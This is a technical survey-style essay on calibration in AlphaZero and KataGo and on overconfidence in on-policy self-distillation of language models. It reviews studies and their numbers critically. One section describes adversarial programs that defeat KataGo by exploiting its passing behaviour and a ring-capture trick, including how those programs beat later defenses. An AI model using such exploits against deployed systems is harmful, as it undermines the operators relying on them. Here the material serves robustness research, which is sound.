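In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. The correct result of any position in these games is known, and in ordinary tic-tac-toe the team could check every legal position. AlphaZero learned to play perfectly with search, but in some winning positions its value head confidently predicted a loss, sometimes while its policy head chose the winning move. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. Grupen and colleagues describe them as "masked by search" because they did not show in the program's play.

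To measure the disagreement, they turned the value head's estimates for the next positions into move probabilities,

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)}},$$

where $v(a)$ is the value after move $a$, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They then took the KL divergence from these to the policy's probabilities. Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The program sometimes chooses its moves from $\pi_v$ instead of from the search, so that it also visits positions its value head favors. It also trains on a rotated, mirrored or color-swapped copy of each position, choosing the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's.

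In tic-tac-toe, the new method halved the disagreement and cut the share of positions with seriously wrong values to 0.6%, about a seventh of AlphaZero's share. For the larger games, the team made AlphaZero repeatedly play the move it rated worst and collected late-game positions that it evaluated incorrectly.

| Game | Disagreement: AlphaZero | Disagreement: VISA-VIS | Squared value error: AlphaZero | Squared value error: VISA-VIS |
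|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 1.41 | 0.33 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 0.98 | 0.43 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

The reduction in disagreement is hard to interpret, because the divergence used to measure it isn't zero even for a perfect network. If one of nine moves wins and the other eight draw, the value-based formula gives the winning move only 25%, so a policy that correctly gives it 100% has a divergence of 1.37. A policy that spreads its probability more evenly could have a lower divergence without being more accurate.

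The value errors are clearer, and they are still large after the remedy. Even VISA-VIS did worse on these positions than a value head that always predicted a draw, which would have an error of at most 1. Choosing positions that AlphaZero had misjudged also exaggerates the improvement, because any newly trained network would probably get some of them right.

A reliability diagram plots predicted win probabilities against how often the predicted side wins. Drawing one for the same ordinary positions before and after search would show calibration more fairly. The examples from Joshi and from Monroe and Chalmers, and the positions collected by Grupen and colleagues, were noticed or selected for their large errors, so they can't replace such a comparison.

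### Go positions that KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues trained programs to find KataGo's weaknesses by playing against it. Training the first program took about 0.1% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. The program secures one corner and leaves a few stones elsewhere. KataGo then passes, apparently treating those stones as already lost. The program passes too, which ends the game, and under the rules for computer Go, KataGo gets no points for areas that still contain enemy stones.

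KataGo won only three of 250 sampled games, yet after its last move in every game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the value head predicted a win by about 135 points one move before KataGo lost by 86. The opponent's value head was almost perfectly calibrated in the same games. It predicted a 98.6% chance of winning, and the opponent won 98.8% of the time. A single pass can therefore give accurate probabilities in such positions if the network has trained on them.

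With eight simulations per move, KataGo lost only 15% of its games. But an opponent that modeled KataGo's search won 88% of games at that level, and only 8% when KataGo used 16 simulations. In this case, search prevented losses that the network had not learned to avoid without it.

The second program exposed a weakness that search did not fix. It lured KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

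| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacking program |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

A Go expert on the team also selected ten positions in which KataGo still had a winning move, all from games it lost to an earlier version of the attacking program. KataGo had chosen the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 simulations. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 simulations, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. However, in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

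One likely reason is that the search uses the same value head to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the value head is wrong about every position until the ring is captured, averaging more of its estimates can't correct the error, so the search has to reach the capture itself. A student that copied KataGo's probabilities after search would inherit its overconfidence in these positions.

Attempts to defend KataGo had limited success. Wang and colleagues stopped the first attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. But the rule made KataGo lose points in positions where passing is the best option, and another program learned to exploit that weakness.

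KataGo's developers changed its training in December 2022 to counter the ring attack, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacking program lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network with 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half the computation of its original training. The further-trained attacker used a slightly different version of the ring attack and won 47% of 400 games against the new network with 4,096 simulations and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000. KataGo's extra training had corrected its judgment in the positions it practiced, but not in close variants.

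### Changed rules and changed surroundings

A network can also meet unfamiliar positions when no opponent is looking for its weaknesses. Ruoss and colleagues had their 9-million-parameter model play Chess960, which uses the usual pieces and moves but shuffles each side's back row at the start. It was rated 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. Ratings in the two games may not be directly comparable, but a drop of about 500 points suggests that much of what the model learned depended on familiar positions.

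Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, found that search may not help enough in such cases, even though it can examine the new situation directly. They trained AlphaZero to cross an 8×8 grid with two walls, each with a gap at one end, and then moved both gaps to the opposite ends. Standard AlphaZero did badly, and more simulations hardly improved its results.

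The value head still rated squares near the old gaps as close to the goal. Moving into a wall left the agent where it was and carried no penalty, so the search could keep trying the same blocked route. Each failed step reduced the route's estimated value by only 5%, the standard discount for taking longer, so halving the estimate would take 14 failed steps in a row.

Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search so that it followed the highest value estimates without a bonus for exploration, kept the useful part of its search tree after each move, and rejected any path that returned to a square it had already visited. With all three changes, the agent performed almost optimally even with few simulations. Without the check for repeated squares, its results fell close to zero, and the search concentrated on the area in front of the obstacle even with 512 simulations.

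The experiments measured how quickly the agent reached the goal, not how confident it was. But a search that keeps returning to a blocked route gives it most of the visits, so a student network trained on those visits would learn to place high confidence in that route.

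## Confidence copied from a system that knows or does more

A probability of success depends on the system that will act. A surgeon who succeeds in 95% of operations can truthfully quote that figure, but a trainee who repeats it about their own operations will probably be overconfident. In the same way, confidence copied from a perfectly calibrated teacher model can be miscalibrated for the student model's own performance.

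The copied figure stays correct as long as the student also gives the teacher's answers. If the answers a teacher gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, they are still right 90% of the time when a student repeats them. The error comes from the questions on which the two differ. Suppose each question has one correct answer, the teacher is right 90% of the time, and the student matches the teacher on 80% of questions, whether or not the teacher is right. On the other 20%, the student can be right only where the teacher is wrong, so its accuracy is at most

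$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The copied 90% is then at least 16 points too high.

### A value head without its search

As explained earlier, AlphaZero's value head learns the average result of games between players that search. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, its ideal prediction in position $s$ is

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\text{result} \mid s,\ \text{both sides search}].$$

If an operator turns off the search and plays the policy head's moves, the chance of winning is the average result of games played without search. Training gives the value head no information about those games.

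Suppose White can win a position only by finding four precise moves in a row. With search, AlphaZero finds each move 98% of the time, so it wins $0.98^4 = 92\%$ of its games from there. The policy head alone finds each move 80% of the time, so it wins $0.8^4 = 41\%$. The value head predicts a 92% chance of winning in both cases, which is correct for AlphaZero with search but 51 percentage points too high for the policy head alone.

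An operator could try to correct this using results from games played without search. Suppose that in another, equally common kind of position, White needs only one precise move, which the search finds in 92% of games and the policy head in 85%. The value head gives 92% for both kinds, and the bare network wins 63% of them overall. Replacing 92% with 63% would restore calibration on average, but the corrected estimate would still be the same for positions the network wins 41% of the time and those it wins 85% of the time. A value head that has good resolution for games with search can therefore have poor resolution for games without it.

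The overconfidence gap can be zero even when this error is large. Suppose half the positions that need four precise moves favor White and half favor Black. The value head gives White a 92% chance of winning in the first half and 8% in the second, but White wins 41% and 59% of them. The predictions and the results both average 50%, so the gap is zero, but the ECE is 51 points.

During a search, 92% is the right estimate, because the program will keep searching at every later move. A developer who plans to drop the search could train a separate value output on games the network plays without searching. These games need little compute, since each move takes one pass instead of 800 simulations. The size of the error in real games is hard to guess from playing strength, because when both sides stop searching, their mistakes partly cancel.

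Written reasoning has a similar problem. Lin and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, a method that labels each step of a solution by having a model continue from that step many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. The count estimates the chance of success for the model that wrote the continuations, and a weaker model starting from the same step would succeed less often.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

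In on-policy self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The student gets only the question and writes a solution. The teacher also gets privileged information in its prompt, usually a correct solution, and scores the student's text token by token, as in other on-policy distillation.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much adding the solution to the prompt changes the model's chance of success. They cut off the student's attempts at math problems at points between 10% and 90% of their length and let the model finish them with and without the solution.

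| Model | How the original attempt ended | Correct without the solution | Correct with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong | 37% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | Wrong | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | Right | 97% | 99% |

At the same point in the same failed attempt, 77% confidence would be correct for the smaller model when it is the teacher but 40 points too high when it is the student. Failed attempts were common during training, when only 28% of the smaller model's attempts reached a correct answer and most of the rest hit the length limit. Hossain and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence, so the table gives the success rates that a calibrated confidence would have to match.

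Whether the teacher's extra knowledge makes the student overconfident depends on what the student copies. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the student. The answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. The teacher has seen the answer and gives it 99%. With forward KL, the best student averages the teacher's probabilities, so it gives A

$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70.$$

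The student is calibrated, although the teacher was almost certain every time. Hossain and colleagues prove that this averaging holds for any hidden context, as do Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) in *PAST*. The student's loss can't reach zero, because the teacher has information about each answer that isn't in the question. In this example, 0.56 nats remain.

*Flux-OPD* (2026) writes out the corresponding objective for reverse KL, which averages the divergence over all the contexts the student can't see. *It Takes Two* (2026) shows that minimizing a weighted sum of reverse KLs to two teachers is the same as matching the product of their distributions. For two answers, this means averaging the log-odds, as in the earlier example with two kinds of question:

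$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.7\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.3\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 1.84,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.86$. The student is now overconfident by 16 points. The size of the error depends heavily on how certain the teacher is.

| Teacher's probability for the answer it has seen | Student's probability for A, forward KL | Student's probability for A, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 71% |
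| 99% | 70% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 70% | 94% |

Combining reverse KL with privileged information causes overconfidence when the teacher is nearly certain, but with a teacher that is 90% confident, reverse KL happens to give almost exactly the true rate.

Stated confidence behaves differently. Suppose the teacher ends every response with "99% sure", whether the answer is A or B. It gives those words the same probabilities on every question, so averaging doesn't change them, and the student learns to write "99% sure" under either form of KL. Training compares the words the two models would write and doesn't measure how often answers given with 99% confidence are correct.

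A teacher could instead judge the student's answer, and write "99%" after a right answer and "1%" after a wrong one. Suppose the student always answers A, which is right on 70% of questions, and can't tell which questions those are. Forward KL then trains it to write "99%" on a random 70% of questions and "1%" on the rest. Its average confidence would be close to its accuracy, but its confidence would be no higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

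### Three propositions and their assumptions

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use three propositions to argue that privileged information makes overconfidence a mathematical consequence of on-policy distillation. Let $X$ be the question and $Z$ the privileged information, and let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's success rate on a question is $\mu(X) = P(R=1 \mid X)$, and the probability of success given $Z$ as well is $\mu_T(X,Z) = P(R=1 \mid X,Z)$.

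By Proposition 1, no rule that uses $X$ alone can reproduce $\mu_T$ if $Z$ contains information about the result that $X$ doesn't. The best such rule under squared error is $\mu(X)$, and its remaining error is the variance of $\mu_T$ among questions with the same $X$. The proof is sound, but it doesn't imply overconfidence, because a student that predicts $\mu(X)$ is calibrated. Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual loss prevents the student from learning this average because it compares the two models on each text separately. But forward KL does too, and its best solution is still an average. A student could do worse by memorizing its training questions, but that would be a failure to generalize, which Proposition 1 doesn't cover.

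Proposition 2 concerns entropy. If $A$ is the written solution, then

$$H(A \mid X) = H(A \mid X, Z) + I(A; Z \mid X),$$

where $I$ is the information that $Z$ gives about the solution. The teacher's average entropy is therefore lower than $H(A \mid X)$, and Zhang and colleagues infer that imitating the teacher makes the student too certain.

In this equation, the student's distribution is the average of the teacher's over all possible contexts. This may not hold for a language model, since adding text to its prompt can change its output for reasons unrelated to the information in the text. Hossain and colleagues found that for Qwen3-1.7B, 55% of the difference between teacher and student came from a template that switched on the model's reasoning mode, 15% from the headings and instructions around the solution, and only 30% from the content of the solution.

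The inference about the student also depends on the loss. Under forward KL, the best student's entropy is at least as high as the teacher's average entropy. Zhang and colleagues used reverse KL, which can make the student too certain, but their proof doesn't give the size of the effect or how certain the teacher must be.

A common version of reverse KL is also slow to correct overconfidence that a student already has. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, studied training that scores only the token the student wrote. If the student gave that token probability $p_S$ and the teacher gave it $p_T$, the correction has size

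$$\left|\log p_T - \log p_S\right|\,(1-p_S).$$

The last factor shrinks toward zero as the student becomes certain. If the student gives a token 99% and the teacher gives it 50%, the correction is about 0.007. Cao and colleagues propose using the difference in probability instead, which here is 0.49, about 70 times larger. In their main experiment, the student gave more than 90% to about 72% of the tokens it wrote, but those tokens received only 2.4% of the total correction. These figures concern certainty about the next token, not about whether a whole answer is right. But a stated confidence is also made of tokens, so a student that almost always writes "1.0" may be slow to stop.

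Proposition 3 assumes that developers give the teacher helpful contexts, such as correct solutions, so that the teacher's average success rate is higher than the student's. A student that copies the teacher's expected success will then be overconfident on average. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) reports that earlier work used only verified contexts, so the assumption fits common practice, but the method doesn't require them. Hossain and colleagues mostly gave the teacher one of the student's own unverified attempts, and their 8-billion-parameter model improved more than it did with standard self-distillation.

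Propositions 1 and 3 also conflict unless $\mu_T$ has a different meaning in each. Under Proposition 1, the average of $\mu_T$ for a question equals the student's success rate, whereas Proposition 3 assumes it is higher. Zhang and colleagues avoid a formal contradiction by drawing Proposition 3's contexts from a selected set, but a simpler explanation is that a teacher who has seen the solution can either judge the student's answers or write its own. In the example with A and B, a student that always answers A is right 70% of the time, so perfect judgments of its answers would average 70%. If the teacher writes its own answers, it is right about 99% of the time. Proposition 3 describes a student that learns the teacher's chance of success instead of its own. The teacher's extra knowledge doesn't harm calibration if the teacher's confidence describes the student's answers and the student learns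 the average of that confidence.

Feng and colleagues prove that even a teacher that always succeeds can teach the student nothing. The following example gives the same numbers as their proof. A response consists of $T$ binary digits and is correct only if they all match. The student writes digits at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$. The teacher sees the student's complete response and repeats its last digit throughout, which always succeeds. The student can't know its last digit in advance, so the teacher's advice averages out to a 50% chance of writing 0 or 1 at each position, which matches what the student already does. With ten digits, the teacher's calibrated confidence is 100%, but the student succeeds on average once in 512 attempts.

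### Stated confidence before and after distillation

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, which requires choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs. After each answer, the model wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. They used Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which gives the teacher a correct demonstration, and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which gives it a successful attempt from the student's current batch.

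| Model and task | Confidence: before | Confidence: SDFT | Confidence: SDPO | Gap: before | Gap: SDFT | Gap: SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 89.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen, tool use | 97.1% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 83.1% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo, tool use | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

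In Zhang and colleagues' figures, mean confidence rose after distillation in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose by more, so the overconfidence gap, measured in percentage points, fell each time. This contradicts their conclusion that distillation systematically worsened overconfidence. The ECE also fell in every comparison. The smallest drop was from 32.4 to 32.1 points, for Qwen with SDFT on tool use, and the largest was from 58.7 to 15.7, for Qwen with SDPO on chemistry.

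The rise in confidence still limited the improvement in calibration. SDFT raised Qwen's accuracy on chemistry from 31.0% to 49.1%. If its confidence had stayed at 89.7%, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have fallen to 40.6 points, but it fell only to 48.1. Distillation left two already overconfident models slightly better calibrated, but with stated confidence so close to 100% that there was little room to express doubt.

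Small differences in these figures may not mean much. In the SDFT comparison, every tool-use accuracy is a multiple of 1/68, which suggests the test had only 68 questions. An accuracy near 68% would then have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. In two of the SDPO results, the published ECE is lower than the overconfidence gap, which is impossible if both come from the same answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured resolution with strict pairwise ranking, a version of the AUROC that gives no credit for ties. A model that always states 100% therefore scores 0 instead of 0.5. SDFT cut Qwen's score on tool use from 0.396 to 0.085. Mean confidence was 99.6%, so most comparisons were presumably ties, and an operator could hardly have used the stated confidence to choose which answers to review.

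SDFT raised the score from 0.307 to 0.387 for Qwen on chemistry and from 0.351 to 0.503 for Olmo on tool use, but lowered it from 0.488 to 0.397 for Olmo on chemistry. SDPO raised it in all four settings. Distillation from a teacher with privileged information can therefore reduce resolution, but doesn't always do so.

The experiments also don't show that privileged information caused the overconfidence, because ordinary training for accuracy left about as much of it as distillation did. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and has no teacher. GRPO's ECE was 0.6 to 6.7 points higher than SDPO's in three of the four settings and 2.8 points lower in the fourth.

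The wording of the teacher's prompt may explain part of the SDFT result. In the published tool-use example, the demonstration ends with a line that gives the confidence as 1.0, and the teacher could copy that number without estimating anything from the solution. Comparing demonstrations with and without that line would separate the effect of knowing the answer from the effect of seeing "1.0", but Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

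They also propose a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", under which more capable models remain overconfident. To support it, they tested twelve commercial and open models from 2025 and early 2026 on the chemistry questions. Many were badly overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was right 57.6% of the time but stated an average confidence of 100%. However, the most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 83.8% of the time with a mean confidence of 83.8% and an ECE of only 2.7 points, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. These exceptions show that overconfidence is common in capable models but not a law, and the developers haven't disclosed enough about training for anyone to attribute it to distillation.

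### Training on the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on the solution but replaces its confidence with the student's measured success rate. For each training question, the student writes several solutions, usually eight, and a program checks which are correct. If six of eight are correct, the success rate is 75%. The developers then replace the confidence in both the student's text and the teacher's prompt with 0.75, and distill as before. They repeat the measurement throughout training because the student's success rate changes as it learns.

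The target now describes the system that will act. SDPO already generates several attempts per question, so the measurement adds only the work of checking them. For SDFT, the developers have to generate the extra attempts. When deployed, the student still writes one answer and one confidence estimate.

The next table gives the ECE in percentage points and the ranking score, with and without CaOPD.

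| Model and task | Base method | ECE without | ECE with CaOPD | Ranking without | Ranking with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | SDFT | 48.6 | 26.6 | 0.387 | 0.599 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDFT | 32.1 | 22.8 | 0.085 | 0.555 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDFT | 42.9 | 17.6 | 0.397 | 0.568 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDFT | 30.4 | 17.7 | 0.503 | 0.580 |
| Qwen, chemistry | SDPO | 15.7 | 14.1 | 0.571 | 0.669 |
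| Qwen, tool use | SDPO | 29.8 | 13.3 | 0.504 | 0.573 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDPO | 28.6 | 24.1 | 0.505 | 0.654 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDPO | 31.4 | 18.0 | 0.494 | 0.562 |

Both measures improved in all eight settings, while accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +4.7 points. For Qwen on chemistry, two methods that use reinforcement learning to reward calibrated statements reached similar calibration errors, 14.3 and 15.1 points. However, they were less accurate, at 65.8% and 61.6%, compared with 80.3% for CaOPD with SDPO.

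In one tool-use example, the user asked for a Bible verse, and both the SDFT model and the CaOPD model called the right function but added inputs the user hadn't specified. The SDFT model's stated confidence was 1.00, and the CaOPD model's was 0.10. An operator could have caught the CaOPD model's error with almost any confidence threshold.

The students are still far from perfectly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that CaOPD reduced the overconfidence gap from 32.0 points to −0.7 for Qwen with SDFT on tool use. The ECE in that setting is 22.8 points, so large errors in opposite directions must be canceling out in the gap. In a test across model sizes, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) was right about 58% of the time, but its stated confidence was only about 30%. That is underconfidence of about 28 points, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as faithfully reflecting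 the model's limits.

The target also doesn't depend on which answer the student gave. If 12 is correct in the arithmetic example from the beginning, six of the ten solutions are right, so CaOPD would train the student to state 60% after all ten, including those that end in 18. This confidence is calibrated for the question as a whole and can separate easy questions from hard ones, but it can't teach the student to recognize a bad attempt at a question it usually gets right.

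With fewer than eight attempts per question, the student remained overconfident, probably again because training works on words instead of numbers. With a single attempt, the target is always 0 or 1. On questions the student gets right 70% of the time, reverse KL favors "1" because it is the more common target. Eight attempts allow intermediate targets, such as 0.625 or 0.75.

CaOPD normally requires a way to check answers. When there isn't one, Zhang and colleagues count how often the student's attempts agree with an answer the teacher generated using its privileged information. For Qwen with SDFT, this gave ECEs of 27.1 points on chemistry and 24.0 on tool use, only slightly worse than with checked answers. Agreement among the student's own attempts would be a less reliable check, because a student can make the same mistake every time.

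To see whether the calibration carries over to new tasks, they trained models on one task and tested them on the other.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | ECE: SDFT | ECE: CaOPD | Ranking: SDFT | Ranking: CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Tool use | Chemistry | 59.9 | 35.8 | 0.353 | 0.348 |
| Olmo | Tool use | Chemistry | 57.4 | 37.1 | 0.287 | 0.411 |
| Qwen | Chemistry | Tool use | 32.9 | 30.7 | 0.166 | 0.332 |
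| Olmo | Chemistry | Tool use | 38.1 | 32.0 | 0.360 | 0.428 |

When the models were trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, CaOPD reduced the ECE by more than 20 points. Qwen's mean confidence was 70% on tool use and 33% on chemistry, where it was right 44% of the time, so it had not just memorized the average confidence of its training task. Yet its confidence ranked the chemistry answers no better than with SDFT. When the models were trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, the ECE improved only slightly, and Qwen again stated 95% confidence while getting 65% right. These results show only partial transfer, although Zhang and colleagues describe CaOPD as teaching a general skill of self-assessment.

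They also trained models on the two tasks in turn and tested them on the more recent one. After training on tool use and then chemistry, Qwen's ECE on chemistry was 51.3 points with SDFT and 12.6 with CaOPD. After chemistry and then tool use, its ranking score on tool use was 0.510 with CaOPD and 0.000 with SDFT, which means that no right answer from the SDFT model had a higher stated confidence than any wrong one. Zhang and colleagues call the SDFT result "calibration forgetting", but a test of forgetting would have to measure calibration on the earlier task.

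### Agents that reach different situations

An agent takes many steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, such as searching, calling tools and editing files. Lin and colleagues consider an estimator $\hat R(h_t)$ that predicts the agent's final success from its history $h_t$, the record of everything that has happened up to step $t$. Suppose the estimator is calibrated on histories that a teacher agent produced, and a developer then uses it with a student agent. The calibration-transfer gap is

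$$\Delta(\pi_S) = \sup_c \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_S}\bigl[Y \mid \hat R(h_t) = c\bigr] - c\,\right|.$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $\tau$ is a complete run by the student, and $Y$ is its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The formula gives the largest gap, over all confidences $c$, between $c$ and the student's actual success rate at that confidence. We assume this gap is zero for the teacher.

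The gap can grow even if the student is as likely as the teacher to succeed from any given situation. Suppose the estimator gives 80% to two kinds of history that it can't distinguish. In one, everything has gone well, and the teacher succeeds 90% of the time. In the other, the agent has made an unnoticed mistake, and the teacher succeeds 50% of the time. If three quarters of the teacher's histories are free of mistakes, 80% is correct on average. A student that makes more mistakes might have equal numbers of each kind. Its success rate would then be 70%, even if it handled each kind as well as the teacher.

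The student is usually less capable as well. If it succeeds 75% of the time from the histories without mistakes and 20% from the others, its overall success rate is 47.5%, and the estimator's 80% is 32.5 points too high. An estimator that recognized the unnoticed mistakes would remove the error caused by the different mix of histories, but it would still overestimate the student's success because it would predict the teacher's chance of recovering.

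Early mistakes matter more in long tasks. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that when a student imitates a teacher's actions with a small error rate $\varepsilon$, its total loss over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$, because one mistake can lead to situations the teacher never demonstrated. For example, with an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, a student loses an average of half a step if each mistake affects only its own step, but about 11 steps if the first mistake ruins that step and every later one.

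On-policy distillation addresses part of this problem by having the teacher advise the student in the situations the student reaches. But the teacher may know facts the student still has to find, so its confidence can be wrong for the student. In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) examined 396 searches that had helped a student answer a question. Giving the teacher the fact being searched for lowered its score for the search in 63% of cases.

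Lin and colleagues note that how on-policy distillation affects the calibration-transfer gap is untested. Among the 120 core papers in their survey, they found none that measured whether predictions of final success were calibrated on histories generated by a student agent. The formula for the gap takes the largest difference at any confidence level, so a level that the estimator rarely uses could determine the result by chance. It also combines all steps, so predictions that are too low early in a run can hide ones that are too high later. To correct the estimator, a developer can let the student run on its own, record whether each run succeeds, and fit the estimator to those histories. As with CaOPD, this replaces the teacher's chance of success with the student's.

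## Checking, asking and abstaining after distillation

A student model can keep its probabilities calibrated and still lose the habit of checking, asking or declining to answer, because its teacher may never have needed to.

### A teacher who can see the tiger

The tiger problem, which Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues made a standard example in the 1990s, shows this in its simplest form. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal chances, and treasure is behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the treasure door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. Before choosing, the player may listen as often as they like. Listening takes away 1 point each time and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

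A teacher who can see the tiger opens the treasure door at once and earns 10. Over many games it opens each door half the time and never listens. A student that can't see the tiger learns to do the same, so it opens a door at random, with an expected payoff of

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45.$$

This student's probabilities are correct. Averaging the teacher's certain choices gives 50% for each door, which is how likely each is to hide the treasure. But the teacher gives listening a probability of zero in every game, so the average is also zero. On-policy distillation doesn't fix this, because the teacher still has access to the tiger's location in any situation the student reaches and still picks a door to open.

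Suppose the student listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door $k$ more times than behind the other. The chance that the tiger is behind that door is then $0.85^k / (0.85^k + 0.15^k)$.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the right door | Average number of listens | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at random | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| Open after a lead of 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| Open after a lead of 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
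| Open after a lead of 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Open after a lead of 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Opening a door breaks even only at about 91% confidence, so one growl isn't enough. The best rule is to keep listening until one door has three more growls than the other. A student that has learned to listen but treats the first growl as conclusive still loses 7.5 on average. To act well, it needs both to listen and to estimate soundly when to stop.

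A teacher that plans with only the information the student will have would demonstrate the lead-of-three rule. This teacher earns 5.2 instead of 10, but a student that copies it also earns 5.2 instead of losing 45.

Researchers call the underlying problem the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* (2024) illustrates it with a maze in which the expert always sees the goal but the imitator sees it only from nearby. Because the expert walks straight to the goal, the imitator never learns to explore. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) addresses the problem by mixing imitation with reinforcement learning and adjusting the balance during training.

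*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people. People can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot has no sense of touch and would have to look at a doubtful fruit from several sides, which nobody demonstrates. The paper's method infers from the demonstrations what the expert is trying to achieve, then plans with the robot's own knowledge. Because the expert never explores, the method can't infer the penalty for exploring from the demonstrations, and the developer has to assume one.

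The gap can also arise when there is nothing to explore. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a version of the tiger problem in which the student should always choose the left door. For example, if the reward for a correct choice is 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and a wrong choice gets nothing, always choosing left averages 1, while copying the informed teacher's even split between the doors averages 0.75. The teacher's choices don't show how much reward depended on each one.

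A teacher whose only advantage over the student is more computation should leave a similar gap in the student's training. If the teacher can multiply two large numbers by reasoning at length, it never needs a calculator, and its final answers won't teach a single-pass student to use one.

### Written solutions with the doubt removed

Language models that reason in writing often check their work after writing "Wait" or "Hmm". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied how this changes when the teacher has seen the solution. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 math problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and counted how often ten words that often signal doubt appeared, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

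| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Length in tokens | Words of doubt | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A solution the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full correct solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

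When the model could see the full solution, it wrote about a seventh as much, which accounts for a large part of the drop in words of doubt from 182.5 to 8.8. But it also used those words a third as often per token.

Kim and colleagues then trained the model in two separate runs, each on 800 of its own correct solutions. The model wrote one set unguided and the other with the full solution in view. The table gives the model's accuracy on four sets of competition problems. AIME, the hardest, is a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad.

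| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Unguided solutions | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Guided solutions | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every training solution was correct, so wrong answers in the data can't explain the damage. The guided solutions went almost directly to the right approach, as the informed teacher goes directly to the right door. A student that copies them commits to an approach just as quickly, but without knowing whether it works.

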